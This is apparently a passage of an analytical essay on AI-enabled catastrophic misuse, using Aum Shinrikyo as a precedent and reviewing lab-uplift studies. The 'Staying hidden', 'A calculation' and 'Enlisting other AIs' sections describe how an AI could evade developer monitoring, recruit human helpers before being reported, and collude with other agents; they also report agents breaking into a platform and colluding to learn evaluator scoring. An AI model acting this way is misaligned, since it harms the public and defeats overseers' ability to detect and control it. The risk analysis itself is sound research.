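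The argument depends on what kind of tacit knowledge Endo lacked. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds: muscle memory, such as knowing how to handle a pipette; small adjustments that an expert could put into words but nobody has written down; and knowledge that comes from combining several specialties. He expects AI to help little with muscle memory and more with the other two. Aum was short of people from other specialties and too secretive to consult any, so an AI might have helped it most with the third kind.

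*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

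So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 12 percent to finish without AI and 27 percent with it. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit from those models is therefore quite possible, but a very large one is unlikely.

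Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn tacit, manual skills better by watching than by reading. More than half of the people without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

None of this refutes Sandbrink, because Endo was a virologist working with bacteria, not a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to bridge this kind of gap. But Endo may have been less expert than Sandbrink assumes, since Sandbrink says he had a doctorate and Leitenberg says he had a master's degree. Testing whether AI can bridge the gap would require a trial with experienced scientists, and METR warns that such trials will be much harder to run.

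The models have also improved. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held the participants back, lack of manual skill was not their only obstacle, and better models could remove some of the difficulty, though only another laboratory trial can show how much.

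AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where a comparison was possible. The AI alone often did better than the beginners using it, so they were not getting the best out of it.

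Some researchers think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case is better evidence about chemistry than about biology, where Danzig and colleagues thought practical skill mattered more. In October 2026 Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argued that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is not a reliable safeguard.

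Automation may also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe AI agents that ran a robot and grew cells about as well as people do by hand. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists several such advances but notes that none demonstrates a complete weapons effort.

Laboratory trials could also exaggerate the danger. Hong and colleagues gave their participants an equipped laboratory, materials and no reason to hide, whereas Aum's biologists had trouble with equipment, supplies and secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that laws and treaties push researchers towards harmless substitute tasks, and that much of the relevant data is secret. Even a big effect in the laboratory might raise the real risk by less than expected. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill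 Uplift* thought that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI.

A current model would probably have corrected some of Endo's mistakes. But it could not have given him dangerous bacteria, and Leitenberg considers their absence the most important reason the anthrax program failed. It also would not have changed a movement that punished people for doubting. Aum needed a chemist, but an AI that can supply most of the knowledge might instead need a person who can do careful manual work, or simply one who can open a door.

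### Staying hidden

Aum had years to make mistakes, partly because the Japanese police were slow to investigate a religious corporation. An AI might have less time, because the company that runs it can read its conversations, look for suspicious ones and shut down an account without a search warrant. The company might still act too late, as the police did with Aum despite plenty of warning.

Conversations with an AI usually leave a written record. Asahara gave many of his orders in person, and courts had to reconstruct them from the testimony of men who blamed one another. A chat log would show who said what and when, and could lead investigators to other people the AI had approached. This advantage shrinks if the AI is running on computers outside its developer's control, or if the helper deletes his copy. Records also help only if somebody examines them, and the police could use Aum's lists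 of contacts only after arresting the people carrying them.

An AI would be less exposed than Aum in one way, because it has no commune for the police to raid. Aum repeatedly interrupted its weapons work because it feared a search. An AI could avoid these interruptions until it needed a laboratory or workshop. If it used an employee's laboratory, the police would have even more trouble finding the work. Chan and colleagues note that insiders can get around the identity and authorization checks that stop other people.

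### A calculation

Nobody has measured how many people would help an AI commit a serious crime, or how many would report being asked. The numbers here are assumptions, meant only to show how the quantities depend on one another.

Suppose an AI approaches 1,000 people. One in 100 agrees to help, and one in 20 of those has useful access. One in 50 of the people approached reports it, and nobody both helps and reports. The expected numbers are 0.5 useful helpers (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05) and 20 reports (1,000 × 0.02).

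Each approach therefore has a 0.0005 chance of producing a useful helper and a 0.02 chance of producing a report. If the AI approaches people one at a time until one of these happens, the chance that the helper comes first is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.02), or about 2.4 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption by a factor of ten.

| Change | Useful helpers expected | Reports expected | Chance that a helper comes before a report |
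|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 people approached | 5 | 200 | 2.4% |
| One in 10 agrees | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Half have useful access | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| One in 500 reports it | 0.5 | 2 | 20% |

Approaching more people brings in more helpers but also proportionally more reports, so it does not improve the odds of finding a helper before someone reports the approach. The other three assumptions affect those odds equally, so the most important is the one that could be furthest from the truth.

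The share who agree is the most uncertain figure. One in 100 is probably far too high for a serious crime, given that only 4 percent of volunteers at the Unification Church's workshops were full-time members two years later. If one in 10,000 agreed, the chance of finding a useful helper before a report would fall to about one in 4,000. The share with useful access cannot rise above 100 percent. An employer has the most influence over the reporting rate, and can raise it, for example, by telling staff whom to call and not punishing them for having talked to the AI.

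A report also helps only if the authorities act on it, and the lawyers' warning to the police about Asahara's sermons in 1994 led to nothing. On the same assumptions, if the authorities acted on only one report in 50, the chance of a useful helper coming before an effective report would rise from 2.4 to 56 percent.

The calculation overstates the defenders' chances for two reasons. First, an AI could approach many people at once. If it approached 10,000, it would almost certainly find at least one useful helper, but about 200 people would report it. The outcome would then depend on whether the helper could finish the job before somebody connected the reports. Second, people who see nothing wrong with a request have no reason to report it. If one in 10 agreed and only one in 1,000 reported it, the AI would find a useful helper before the first report 83 percent of the time. However, people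 who do not know what their work is for can usually contribute less.

It is also unfair to the defenders, because it treats each approach as independent. One early report could lead a company to warn all its staff, and fewer of them would then agree.

### Enlisting other AIs

An AI might not need many people if it could get help from other AIs. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

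More than half of these agents joined in, whereas about nine in ten people at the Unification Church's workshops did not join the Church. The comparison is loose because the agents were all in the same evaluation. They probably had much the same goal from the start, so they resembled colleagues who agree to cheat more than converts who give up their old loyalties. This is also why the incident is worrying, since copies of one model may need very little persuading to work together, an advantage Asahara did not have with his recruits.

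Other AIs could do the planning, the research and any work on a computer. They could not enter a locked laboratory without a robot, so an AI that needed something from inside might still have to find a person to get it.

### Aum in arguments about AI

Several works on AI risk use Aum to show what a small group can do. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, open their chapter on malicious use with the subway attack. They say the attack seriously injured 5,800 people, though Danzig and colleagues put the number who suffered serious physical harm at only a few hundred. Hendrycks and colleagues then cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They think the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, and that AI could multiply that number many times.

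Aum's history complicates this argument, because its biological program failed even though it had a trained virologist, plenty of money and several years. The number of people with the right skills matters, but so does whether they belong to a group that can use those skills. The argument also holds only if the new people would be as likely to want a pandemic as the existing 30,000, which nobody knows.

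In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues write that Aum operated "with limited expertise" and that similar groups could do far worse with AI. This description is fair to Aum's biologists and the builders of its sarin factory, but it fits Tsuchiya, a trained chemist, less well. Aum's chemical attacks therefore show what a group could do with a specialist, and are weak evidence about what an AI could do for a group without one.

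Both works focus mainly on the risk that AI could give people who already want to attack the ability to do so. Aum instead took Tsuchiya, who already had the ability, and made him willing to use it. A persuasive AI with expert knowledge could in principle provide both the ability and the motivation, though the evidence that AI can teach is much stronger than the evidence that it can lead someone to kill.

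Past cases cannot settle whether an AI will ever do either on a large scale. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes that some analysts write detailed scenarios of possible AI disasters, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

### Aum as a misleading precedent

Governments have generalized from Aum before. Until 1995, American counterterrorism officials assumed terrorists might want chemical or biological weapons for bargaining but would not use them. Reader's *Globally Aum* (2012) describes how the subway attack overturned this view. In July 1995, the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator said more such attacks were likely. Between 1998 and 2001, the American government spent billions of dollars on protection against chemical and biological weapons.

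A few specialists objected, including the political scientist David Rapoport, who argued in 1999 that Aum had not opened a new era, that the spending was wasteful, and that ordinary weapons should remain the main concern. Two years later, al-Qaeda attacked the United States with hijacked airliners. Reader believes Aum had shaped official thinking so strongly that those attacks came as a surprise, though he thinks it would be an overstatement to say that Aum directly helped them succeed. British emergency services rehearsed for a chemical attack on the London Underground in 2003, and suicide bombers attacked it with explosives in 2005.

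Reader also gives the officials some credit. They had concluded from Aum that religious groups might kill large numbers of people indiscriminately, as al-Qaeda later did. They were wrong mainly about the weapon. Someone who generalizes from Aum to AI could make a similar mistake by watching for converted scientists and missing a bribed clerk.

Leitenberg, writing in 2018, was harsher. He recalled that prominent Americans had predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, and that none had come. He added that official assessments had included millions of simulated attacks with high-quality biological agents, but no analysis of who could make them. He rated the threat at that time as very low.

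He was writing before today's AI systems existed, so we can't tell from his record how much they change. An AI might help someone overcome an obstacle that stopped earlier groups. But his objection still applies to any scenario that starts with a finished weapon, or with an AI that already has a devoted chemist.

Leitenberg makes one major exception to his skepticism, the anthrax letters of 2001. He considers the case extremely important for judging what to expect and complains that few analysts include it when they discuss terrorists. If he is right that a biodefense researcher sent the letters, one employee with the right skills and a legitimate job did what Aum's biologists could not do in years. As far as anyone knows, nobody recruited him, so the case shows how much damage an insider can do but not how easily someone else could persuade an insider to help.
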